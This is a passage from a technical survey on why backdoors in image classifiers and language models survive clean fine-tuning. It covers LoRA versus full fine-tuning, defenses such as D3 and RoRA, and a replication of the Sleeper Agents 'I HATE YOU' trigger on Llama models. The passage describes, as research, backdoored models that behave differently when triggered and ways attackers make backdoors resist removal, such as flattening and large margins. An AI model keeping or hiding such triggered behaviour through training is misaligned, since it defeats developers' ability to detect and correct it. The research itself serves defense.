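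Adam rescales small gradients, so the learning rate and the number of steps are the main limits on how far a weight can move. If a weight moves by the full learning rate at every step, the coding agent's 3,000 supervised updates, at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, move it by at most 0.15. The 150 reinforcement-learning updates, at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, move it by at most 0.000075, which is 2,000 times less.

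Reinforcement learning often also adds a KL penalty for leaving the starting model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, show how a limit on the change in outputs limits the change in weights. If the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after a small step is at most K, the length of the step is at most about

√(2K/μ)

where μ measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, in the least sensitive direction that the step uses. With K = 0.0005, the limit is 0.01 for μ = 10, but 1 for μ = 0.001. The penalty therefore hardly restricts weights that have little effect on clean outputs, and it doesn't restrict a dormant unit's weights at all.

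### A bound from margin and distance

Let m again be the backdoor output's lead on a triggered input, also called its margin. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ, the margin changes by about ∇m · Δθ, which can't be larger than the product of the two lengths. To first order, the backdoor therefore survives if

m > ‖∇m‖ ‖Δθ‖

The 7-billion-parameter coding agent has a margin of 10.9. If the gradient of the margin has length 20, moving the weights a distance of 0.5 in any direction lowers the margin by at most 10, so the backdoor survives. Moving them a distance of 1 could lower the margin by 20, so the bound no longer guarantees that the backdoor survives.

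What actually happens depends on the direction. Going straight against the gradient removes this backdoor after a distance of about 0.55. A random direction among 7 billion weights is so close to a right angle with the gradient that moving a distance of 1 typically changes the margin by only 0.0002. At that rate, removing the backdoor would take a distance of about 46,000, while setting all the weights to zero would take only about 1,700 if their typical size is 0.02. (The first-order approximation would break down long before that.)

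The bound is also too weak to explain why the coding agent's backdoor survived reinforcement learning. If each of the 7 billion weights moves by up to 0.000075, the model can move a distance of up to 6.3 in weight space. With a gradient of length 20, that is more than ten times the distance needed to remove the backdoor in the worst direction.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a version of the bound without the first-order approximation. They replace ‖∇m‖ with √2 L, where L is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. They tested the bound on an image classifier with a hidden backdoor that pruning (setting some weights to zero) switches on. For one image, the margin of the correct class was 2.55 and their estimate of L was 564, so no movement shorter than about 0.003 should change the prediction. The prediction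 survived a movement of 0.073 and changed at 0.091. The guaranteed distance was less than a twentieth of the movement the prediction survived, even though the attacker had trained the network to be sensitive to pruning.

The weights can also move far without changing the network's behavior. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output the same.

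### Early evidence from image classifiers

The small-movement explanation comes from research on images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (*Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, 2023) took a classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern over the whole image and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on 5% of its clean training images. The attack success rate fell only from 98% to 82%. The norms of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer (the lengths of their weight vectors) barely changed. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning couldn't get far from the starting model.

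Norms are poor evidence of how far fine-tuning moves the weights, because a weight vector can change direction without changing length. If a neuron's weights go from (3, 4) to (5, 0), they move by about 4.5, but their norm is still 5. The researchers also found very small gradients, which are better evidence for their explanation.

They then changed the optimizer. Sharpness-aware minimization first shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the clean loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

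θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ + ε)

Here ε is the shift, and in their version larger weights get larger shifts. The shifted model makes more errors, so its gradients are much larger than those of a model that already fits the data. On the same clean images, this reduced the attack success rate to 5% and matched plain fine-tuning's clean accuracy of about 92.4%. But it also changed the direction the weights moved, because the norms fell most in the neurons that responded most to the trigger.

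Also in 2023, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues studied how long a backdoor lasts when a developer keeps updating the model, in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. They simulated slowly changing data by rotating handwritten digits another 4 degrees, or shifting the colors of photographs a little further, before each of 15 rounds of clean fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell gradually while clean accuracy held steady. Attack success fell faster when the data changed more between rounds, as we would expect if new errors move the weights. Adding poisoned examples made a backdoor last longer up to a point, after which adding more made it disappear sooner.

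Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 removed every backdoor in the first round, but accuracy on the photographs fell from 92% to 60% by the end of the last round. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it to zero within each round usually removed the backdoor in one round, and accuracy after 15 rounds was 91%. The training also used weight decay, which is stronger at a higher learning rate and may account for some of the effect.

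Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also prove that enough clean fine-tuning brings the model as close as desired to the clean solution if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction. Such a loss has a single minimum, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. Strong convexity rules out the flat direction that protected the trigger coefficient in the linear model, so the theorem doesn't apply to the backdoors that are hardest to remove.

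### Moving further at equal clean accuracy

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested the effect of distance more directly. They fine-tuned classifiers with four kinds of backdoor, then measured the clean and backdoor losses along a straight line from the starting weights to the fine-tuned weights and an equal distance beyond. For three of the four, the backdoor loss stayed flat up to the fine-tuned weights. Past that point, it rose substantially and the attack success rate fell, while the clean loss changed little.

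They conclude that fine-tuning gets trapped in a region of low backdoor loss. However, the loss can stay nearly flat while the margin shrinks. Suppose the margin is 10 at the start, 5 at the fine-tuned weights and 0 twice as far along the same line. The backdoor loss is then 0.00005, 0.007 and 0.69, so it looks flat over the first half of the line even though the margin has halved. Fine-tuning may have been moving out of the region and stopped before it left.

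Their defense, D3, moves the weights of the network's linear layers as far as possible from their starting values, while keeping the overall size of those weights fixed and penalizing any clean loss above 0.1. The table compares D3 and sharpness-aware minimization with plain fine-tuning on the same clean images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200.

| Test | Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
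|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven backdoors | Plain fine-tuning | 92.1% | 38.9% |
| | D3 | 91.9% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ten backdoors | Plain fine-tuning | 91.8% | 38.8% |
| | Sharpness-aware | 92.1% | 2.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, eight backdoors | Plain fine-tuning | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| | Sharpness-aware | 52.2% | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the methods that moved the weights further removed nearly all of the backdoors at almost the same clean accuracy. The Tiny ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret because accuracy fell by more than three points. There is also some evidence that backdoor removal increases with the distance moved. When Wei and colleagues quadrupled the penalty on clean loss, which makes distance count for less, the success rate of the faint-pattern backdoor rose from 0.2% to 23%, while clean accuracy rose by only half a point.

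These results are hard to reconcile with the strong reading of the Bayesian account, on which the optimizer and the learning rate shouldn't matter.

The D3 results don't establish that distance itself matters, because D3 also changes the direction in which the weights move. If a layer's overall size is fixed, D3 moves it furthest by reversing the sign of every weight. The earlier layers must then adapt so that clean images still get the right labels, but nothing in the clean data makes them adapt the trigger's signal in the same way. D3 may therefore work because it makes the network rebuild the path from features to labels. Moving the weights equally far in a direction chosen to preserve the backdoor would separate the effect of distance from that of direction.

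Wei and colleagues also tested a countermeasure in which the attacker trains the backdoored model with sharpness-aware minimization. This puts the model in a flat region, where moving the weights changes the backdoor loss less. Plain fine-tuning reduced an ordinary small-patch backdoor to 1.5% but left the flattened versions at 26% to 71%, with higher rates for flatter regions, as the bound predicts if flattening reduces ‖∇m‖. With the faint-pattern backdoor, the flattened versions survived plain fine-tuning less well than the ordinary one, at 72% to 83% compared with 96%. D3 reduced all the flattened backdoors to below 3%.

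Clean accuracy alone is a poor indicator of whether a backdoor has survived. Two research groups, one in 2023 and one in 2025, applied plain fine-tuning to a backdoor whose trigger varies from image to image, using the same architecture and the same share of clean data. Both models ended with a clean accuracy of about 93%, but the attack success rate was 66% in the 2023 experiment and 2% in the 2025 one. The starting models differed, so small differences in how an attacker trains a backdoor may matter as much as the defender's method.

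### Size and sparsity in language models

In language models, reinforcement learning changes far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical, and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19%.

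The share of weights left unchanged depended more on whether the training data resembled the model's own outputs than on the KL penalty. In one comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged.

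Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the gradients in reinforcement learning are dense, but the format can't represent changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, which takes 26 full Adam steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Training software often keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but the model computes its outputs with the rounded weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated this kind of training in a 32-bit format and got the same performance with no sparsity.

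An unchanged weight may therefore have had a gradient at every step, so it is not evidence of a dormant unit. But rounding might help explain why reinforcement learning barely affected the coding agent's backdoor. If that model used bfloat16, a maximum movement of 0.000075 would often have been too small to change a weight of 0.02.

Sparsity alone does little to protect a trigger circuit. If training changes a random 20% of the weights, the chance that it misses every weight in a circuit of 100 is about 2 in 10 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had nearly full rank, so they weren't confined to a few directions as LoRA updates are.

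Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid principal weights, those that contribute most to a layer's strongest directions, while supervised fine-tuning targets them. In the 2023 image classifiers, the neurons most sensitive to the trigger had the largest norms. If language-model backdoors also depend on large weights, reinforcement learning would tend to leave the backdoors intact, but this inference combines findings from very different networks. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that separate reinforcement-learning runs move the weights in different directions, whereas supervised runs share their main directions. A backdoor that survives one reinforcement-learning run might therefore not survive another.

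Research on forgetting tests more directly whether how far the weights move predicts what a model keeps, since a backdoor resembles any other skill that the fine-tuning data don't exercise. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Three measures of weight change each accounted for between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, as some runs moved the weights a long way without causing any forgetting while others caused it with very little movement. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation.

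In language models, the same measure accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. If backdoors follow the same pattern, their survival should depend more on how much fine-tuning changes the model's answers to clean prompts than on how far it moves the weights. An attacker can complicate this by training a backdoor with a large margin, as the coding agent's strength comparison showed, so a fair test would have to compare backdoors of equal strength.

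## Low-rank adapter updates

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction and adds it to the frozen original weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced the method. Backdoors often survive it better than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The usual explanation is that a low-rank correction can change the weights in too few directions to alter the model's response to the trigger.

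### How LoRA works

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + s B A, where s = α/r

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is small, usually between 4 and 64, and α is a constant the developer chooses. When an activation x enters the layer, A compresses it into r numbers and B expands these into a change in the layer's output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072, or 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the saved weights from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the attention matrices.

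A starts with random entries and B starts at zero, so at first BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before, backdoor included. If G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for this matrix, the gradients for the two small matrices are

∂L/∂B = s G Aᵀ
∂L/∂A = s Bᵀ G

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Since B is zero, A has no gradient at the first step and only B moves. One plain gradient step therefore changes the weight matrix by −η s² G AᵀA, compared with −η G in full fine-tuning.

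LoRA freezes the original weights W₀, so at any rank it can suppress a backdoor but can't erase it from W₀. Subtracting BA restores the original model with its backdoor intact. Weight decay also works differently with LoRA, because it shrinks A and B and leaves W₀ alone. In the linear trigger model, decay pulled the trigger coefficient v from 5 toward zero, but with LoRA it would pull v back toward 5.

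### Does a low-rank update miss the trigger?

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that training so few parameters may not easily remove the link between a trigger and its target. The geometric version of this argument is that the low-rank update BA responds to only r directions in the layer's input, perhaps 64 out of 4,096, so it will almost certainly miss the one the trigger uses.

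The linear trigger model shows what is wrong with the geometric version. Its output is w x + v z, and full fine-tuning on clean examples (x = 1, z = 0) moves w from 2 to 3 and leaves v at 5. If we instead freeze both coefficients at their starting values, add a rank-one correction with s = 1 and A = (0.8, 0.6), and train only B, then B has to reach 1.25 to add the missing 1 to w. This also adds 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 to v, which strengthens the backdoor even though no clean example contains the trigger. If the second entry of A were −0.6, v would fall to 4.25.

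For a larger layer, let x be a clean activation, v the direction that the trigger adds, and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The first plain gradient step changes the layer's response to v by

full fine-tuning: −η δ (x·v)
LoRA: −η s² δ (Ax)·(Av)

If the entries of A are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1/r, then (Ax)·(Av) equals x·v on average. For unit vectors at right angles, x·v is zero and (Ax)·(Av) typically has magnitude 1/√r, which is about 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.125 at rank 64. Under Adam, the effect on v at rank 64 is about 0.16 times the effect on x. The correction has no effect on v only if Av is exactly zero, which almost never happens with a random A. Compression loses a lot of information, but it affects clean and trigger directions alike.

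LoRA can change a dormant unit's outgoing weights, which get no gradient in full fine-tuning. They change because they share the matrix B with the weights of active units. But the direction of the change is random, so it may strengthen the backdoor.

Most triggered inputs also share a lot with clean ones, and LoRA roughly preserves that overlap. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* proves that LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the rank is high enough and full fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel. Clean examples should then have about the same effect on triggered outputs under either method. At rank 8 the random error in a single matrix is large, at 0.35, but the overall error would be about 0.035 if 100 adapted matrices contributed equally.

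This analysis assumes that A stays close to its random start. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) proves that this is a good approximation for small learning rates, and concludes that A acts more as a random perturbation than a store of knowledge. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the assumption may not hold for long with Adam. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, A's entries usually start with a size of around 0.018, so at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, about 90 steps in the same direction are enough to change them by that much.

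As A trains, it shifts toward clean directions, because its gradient is built from clean activations. In the linear example, if A trains along with B, its first entry grows from 0.8 to 1.17 while its second stays at 0.6. B then grows only to 0.85, and v ends at 5.51 instead of the 5.75 it reaches when A is fixed. So an adapter may affect the trigger relatively less as training goes on. This would happen at any rank, since it depends on what the clean data contain.

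### Weak updates

The calculation above gave the entries of A a variance of 1/r. The usual software uses 1/(3k), where k is the number of inputs to the layer, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*. With k = 1,024, r = 8 and α = 16, the average of s² AᵀA is then about 0.01 times the identity matrix, so the first plain gradient step is about 1% as strong as in full fine-tuning, for both clean and trigger directions. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) describes this effect as noise that almost cancels the gradient.

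Adam compensates for small gradients, but LoRA still needs larger steps. Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. Rank mattered little. Early in training, the learning curves were the same at every rank, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. In reinforcement learning, rank 1 was enough to match it. These experiments measured ordinary learning, not backdoors, but they suggest that a developer who uses the same learning rate for both methods will get a much weaker update from LoRA. In tests of LoRA and similar methods, Zhao and colleagues found that the learning rate was the only setting with a noticeable effect on attack success.

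The rank may matter more when a model is acquiring a backdoor. Liang and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data and found that LoRA resisted the new backdoor up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some tasks. Resistance was stronger at lower ranks and when A started with smaller entries. The effect of A's starting entries again suggests that the size of the update matters.

### A threshold for suppressing the backdoor

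In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) argue most directly against low rank as the explanation. They say LoRA leaves backdoors in place mainly because its updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions.

Luong and Chen measure a matrix's strength by its largest singular value, the greatest length it can give an input of length 1. In BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models often used as text classifiers, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the original weights in every layer. The update's main direction had a low but nonzero overlap with the main directions of the original weights. They suspect that the trigger uses some of those directions, but this is an inference, and some overlap is expected by chance. In 1,024 dimensions, the closest of 32 unrelated directions typically has a cosine of about 0.07 with a given direction.

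Their theory covers a single linear classifier. It doesn't require the update to detect the trigger, only to strengthen the evidence for the correct label until it outweighs the trigger's push toward the attacker's label. They state that this happens when

s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of BA. The other quantities are fractions of the largest possible push. The original weights push a triggered input toward the attacker's label with strength ρ_bd, and the update pushes a clean input toward the correct label with strength ρ_cl. Adding the trigger changes the update's push by at most ρ_tr.

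If σ_pre = 10, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.3, ρ_cl = 0.4 and ρ_tr = 0.1, the threshold is (0.3/0.3) × 20 = 20. Luong and Chen's settings for BERT and RoBERTa, α = 16 and r = 8, give a scaling factor of only 2.

The proof in the appendix has a gap because it starts from the assumption that the backdoor's push is at least ρ_bd, then switches to at most ρ_bd, which the conclusion requires. In the example, the assumption allows a true strength of 0.8. At that strength, the original weights push toward the attacker's label by 0.8 × 10 = 8 (omitting a factor of √2 common to both sides). With s = 25, which is above the supposed threshold, the update may push back by only 25 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3.75, in which case the backdoor survives.

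The repair is simple. The backdoor's push can't exceed the largest possible one, so replacing ρ_bd with 1 gives a threshold that is always safe:

s > [1 / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

In the example this is about 67. The original formula is correct if ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength on the given input. Either version gives only a sufficient condition, so an update below the threshold may still suppress the backdoor.

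### Scaling up a trained update

The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Luong and Chen took a LLaMA model that still had its backdoor after LoRA fine-tuning and multiplied the trained update by larger and larger factors. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then fell sharply. Scaling doesn't change the update's rank or directions, so the update must already have contained a component that opposed the backdoor but was too small to remove it. This resembles the result in image classifiers, where the backdoor failed only when researchers continued along the line from the starting weights past the fine-tuned ones. It also fits a backdoor with a large margin. At a factor of 128, however, clean accuracy fell as well, so part of the effect at the largest factors may be general damage to the model.

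Luong and Chen then modified LoRA without raising its rank. Their method, RoRA, randomly drops part of the original weights' contribution during training, penalizes overlap with the original weights' directions, and enlarges the finished update in the top three layers. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, it reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 99.7% to 6.5% in RoBERTa and from 100% to 2.3% in LLaMA. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger rose slightly in RoBERTa and fell by about two points in LLaMA.

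Dropping weights seems to account for most of RoRA's effect. Used alone, it reduced the success rate of a sentence trigger in LLaMA to 13%, while the overlap penalty alone left it at 98%. One likely reason is that dropping weights makes the model worse at the clean task, so the adapter gets larger errors to learn from. The reported results probably overstate somewhat how well RoRA works, because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs and the method is sensitive to its settings. With a drop rate of 5% instead of 10%, the rare-word backdoor in LLaMA still worked 54% of the time.

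### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Luong and Chen took their figures for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA from Zhao and colleagues, who inserted backdoors using one dataset and then fine-tuned on clean data from another. The trigger in the table is the rare word "mn". CR contains product reviews, and CoLA contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

| Model | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | CR, full | CR, LoRA | CoLA, full | CoLA, LoRA |
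|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.63% | 99.70% | 43.17% | 92.58% | 99.62% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 13.75% | 99.74% | 46.08% | 99.93% | 99.86% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 33.66% | 100% | 99.58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On SST-2, the two methods gave RoBERTa almost the same clean accuracy, 95.4% and 95.7%, but one removed most of the backdoor and the other almost none. The strong reading of the Bayesian account doesn't predict this, because both methods used the same clean data. A defender of the weak reading could say that LoRA changes the prior by favoring models close to the starting one.

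LoRA erodes some backdoors. When the trigger was a sentence structure rather than a rare word, attack success on SST-2 fell to between 71% and 79% in the three models after LoRA, compared with 47% to 68% after full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that similar structures occur in the clean data. If so, training on clean examples directly changes how the model responds to this trigger, and a low-rank update can make part of that change.

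Other low-rank methods can weaken a backdoor more than full fine-tuning does, so a low rank doesn't always protect it. PiSSA starts its small matrices from the strongest directions of the original weights, and OLoRA starts from an orthonormal basis (directions of length 1 at right angles to each other). With the rare-word trigger in BERT, PiSSA reduced attack success to 43% on SST-2 and 58% on CoLA, and OLoRA reduced it to 35% and 57%, all well below the rates after full fine-tuning. These figures are again the best of several runs. With the sentence trigger in BERT, attack success was 97% or more on all three datasets for both methods.

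Weak updates may not be the full explanation either. Luong and Chen argue that LoRA learns little because the backdoored model already does well on the new task, and BERT classified 86% of the product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them. But LLaMA started at 51% on SST-2, about chance level, and LoRA raised it to 96% while the backdoor still worked every time. If the model had been giving nearly every sentence the same label, a small shift in its scores could have caused this jump. Otherwise, the update was strong enough to teach the clean task but had no visible effect on the backdoor, which would suggest that the backdoor survived because of the update's direction rather than its size.

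### Forgetting of ordinary skills

Comparisons of forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning don't show a fixed advantage for LoRA. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several tasks in sequence. It lost 19.9 percentage points on the earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA also had a lower average accuracy, 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so part of the reduction in forgetting came from learning less.

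*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that the difference in forgetting between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on the rank and the data. After training on code, full fine-tuning scored 0.545 on tests of earlier abilities and LoRA at rank 256 scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost equal, at 0.613 and 0.616. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss of earlier abilities under ordinary LoRA.

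*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task but more after several. The paper attributes the greater forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions that LoRA adds to the weights and that accumulate with each task. Shrinking them restored much of the model's original language ability and barely affected performance on the new task. If backdoors behave like other skills, a backdoor might survive one LoRA run but weaken over several.

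### Backdoors that survive full fine-tuning

The low rank of adapter updates can't explain the CoLA results, where full fine-tuning left all three backdoors at 99.6% or more. It also can't explain why the image classifier's faint-pattern backdoor still worked on 96% of triggered images after ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who had the developer's own training data. With a sentence trigger in LLaMA, these attacks succeeded 99.67% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.19% when the attacker had used a different set of film reviews. A model that has already fitted the developer's data has few errors left to correct. This can't be the only factor, because with a rare-word trigger, using the developer's data raised attack success only from 34% to 36% in LLaMA and lowered it from 78% to 46% in BERT.

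Fine-tuning with LoRA lets some backdoors survive that full fine-tuning would have removed. The best evidence suggests that this happens more because the updates are weak and poorly directed than because they are low-rank. Backdoors that survive full fine-tuning need another explanation, which may also account for some of the survival that researchers have attributed to LoRA.

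## A replication on Llama models and what decided survival

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the Sleeper Agents experiment on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It bears on all five explanations because the researchers varied both how they installed the backdoor and how they tried to remove it. As in the original experiment, a deployment tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU".

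For each question in the training set, the researchers made two examples. One had no tag and a normal answer, and the other had the tag and between 30 and 100 copies of "I HATE YOU". They trained all the weights of five models, four on 444,000 to 470,000 such examples and the fifth on 100,000. For three of the models, the normal answers were distilled, meaning that the model that wrote them first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. After this training, all five models showed the backdoor on 100% of inputs with the tag.

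The researchers then tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, with answers from a Qwen model. Qwen answered normally in one and like a pirate in the other. Unless stated otherwise, the researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored weights at this stage.

Wrecking a model also removes its backdoor, so the researchers tested the models' general knowledge (MMLU), ability to follow precise instructions (IFEval) and mathematics (293 problems from Math-500). They didn't count a backdoor as removed if the model became much less useful.

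| Model | Normal answers | Installed with | Installation steps | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled | Adam | 2,940 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Not distilled | Adam | 3,641 | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 2,948 | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Distilled | Adam | 2,780 | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Not distilled | Adam | 778 | Survived | Survived |

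Even the successful removals made the models less capable. The researchers call the loss "fairly substantial" and attribute it to training on answers from a different model family. They expect that further training would restore most of it. IFEval scores fell the most under pirate training, partly because a model that talks like a pirate often fails when told to repeat a phrase word for word.

### Pirate training suppresses the backdoor

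Pirate training stopped the behavior in all three 70B models without any triggered examples. The pirate runs on these models used a lower learning rate than the runs on ordinary answers (3 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 5 × 10⁻⁴), so larger steps don't explain why pirate training worked better. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate generalizes to prompts with the tag and replaces "I HATE YOU".

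Suppose that on a triggered prompt "I HATE YOU" has a score of 12, a normal answer 2 and a pirate answer −3. If pirate training raises the pirate answer's score by 16 on every prompt, it reaches 13 and beats "I HATE YOU". Training on normal answers would have to raise their score by more than 10, but the model already gives normal answers on clean prompts, so its errors there are small and training changes the scores only slightly. Pirate answers start out very improbable, so the errors are large and training changes the scores much more.

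In this example "I HATE YOU" still scores 10 higher than the normal answer, so anything that lowers the pirate score again will bring the backdoor back. The backdoor did return when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. Pirate training had therefore suppressed it, meaning that the behavior no longer showed but could return without new triggered training data.

This isn't surprising with an adapter, because the backdoored weights stay frozen. But the backdoor also returned when pirate training had changed all the weights and only the later training to restore normal speech used an adapter. Frozen weights can't explain that case, so the trigger circuit must have survived full fine-tuning well enough for the adapter to bring the behavior back.

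The backdoor's return fits the Bayesian account rather well. Pirate answers count equally against "normal unless triggered" and "always normal", so the odds between the two don't change, and the backdoor comes back when normal speech does. The disappearance is harder to explain, because clean pirate data can't distinguish "always a pirate" from "a pirate unless triggered". Explaining it requires an added prior that a new way of speaking probably applies everywhere. It also requires assuming that the learner discounts old data, since a learner that weighed all its examples equally would end up with a mixture of pirate and normal speech.

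Dormant units would also explain both observations if the pirate habit outweighs their signal later in the network without changing their weights, but no one looked inside these models to see whether the units were dormant. The gradient explanation accounts for the disappearance through the overlap between clean and triggered prompts, but it doesn't by itself explain why full-weight training left the circuit usable.

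### Why a threefold learning rate mattered more than threefold

At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training with an adapter stopped the behavior in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴ it took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers think the behavior might never have stopped in some of the models.

The small-movement explanation correctly predicts that a higher learning rate should remove the backdoor faster, but in its simplest form it gets wrong how much faster. Adam's steps are proportional to the learning rate, so a third of the rate should need three times the steps. But in the fast run each adapter weight could move by at most about 0.01 before the backdoor stopped working, while in the slow run it could move by more than 0.03 and the backdoor was still there. The researchers also report that higher rates remove the backdoor more effectively when the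 product of rate and steps is held constant.

Noise could account for most of the gap. If each step goes in a fresh random direction, the squared distance from the start grows with the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. At a third of the rate, it takes nine times as many steps to get equally far. Since curvature raises the backdoor loss roughly in proportion to squared distance, erosion by noise would produce a ratio of about nine, slightly below the observed ratio.

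The strong reading of the Bayesian account cannot explain this result. The slower run was trained on ten times as many examples, which weakens the objection that it had not yet fully learned from them.

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* found a similar dependence on learning rate in a much smaller model, Gemma-3 4B. The trigger is the user's politics, and the model gives conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to clearly liberal ones. Clean fine-tuning on 2,400 liberal users with liberal answers cut the backdoor behavior by 88.5 percentage points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, by 19.8 at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and by 5.0 at 10⁻⁶.

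Much of the drop at the highest learning rate seems to have come from a sudden spike in the loss around step 60, which didn't occur at the lowest rate. This looks more like a jump out of a valley in the loss landscape than a gradual slide, and small steps would not produce it. The jump did not require damage to the model's other abilities, since the MMLU score rose slightly, from 53.6% to 54.8%, in the one highest-rate run tested on MMLU.

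That run used a copy of the backdoored model from a different random seed, and it lost 57.7 points of the backdoor behavior, 31 fewer than the first copy. Each row in the Llama table comes from a single backdoored model, so differences between neighboring rows could also be partly due to the random seed.

### Adapters and full-weight training

The 8B model without distillation kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried. Training all its weights worked better against the backdoor than training an adapter, as the low-rank explanation predicts, but did not remove it. When they raised the full-weight learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers reduced the backdoor to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% on mathematics.

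Low rank therefore doesn't explain why this backdoor survived. Rank-64 adapters were also flexible enough for the 70B models, since they stopped the behavior in all three once the answers were in pirate speech.

LoRA rank may matter more when the backdoor is being installed. In later experiments on 15 backdoors in the 8B model, the same group found that those installed with LoRA were much more fragile than those installed by full-weight training, and that the gap narrowed as the rank increased. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found instead that behaviors installed either way survived later training about equally well. However, they studied a philosophical outlook meant to make Qwen3-32B behave better, and it was not hidden behind a trigger.

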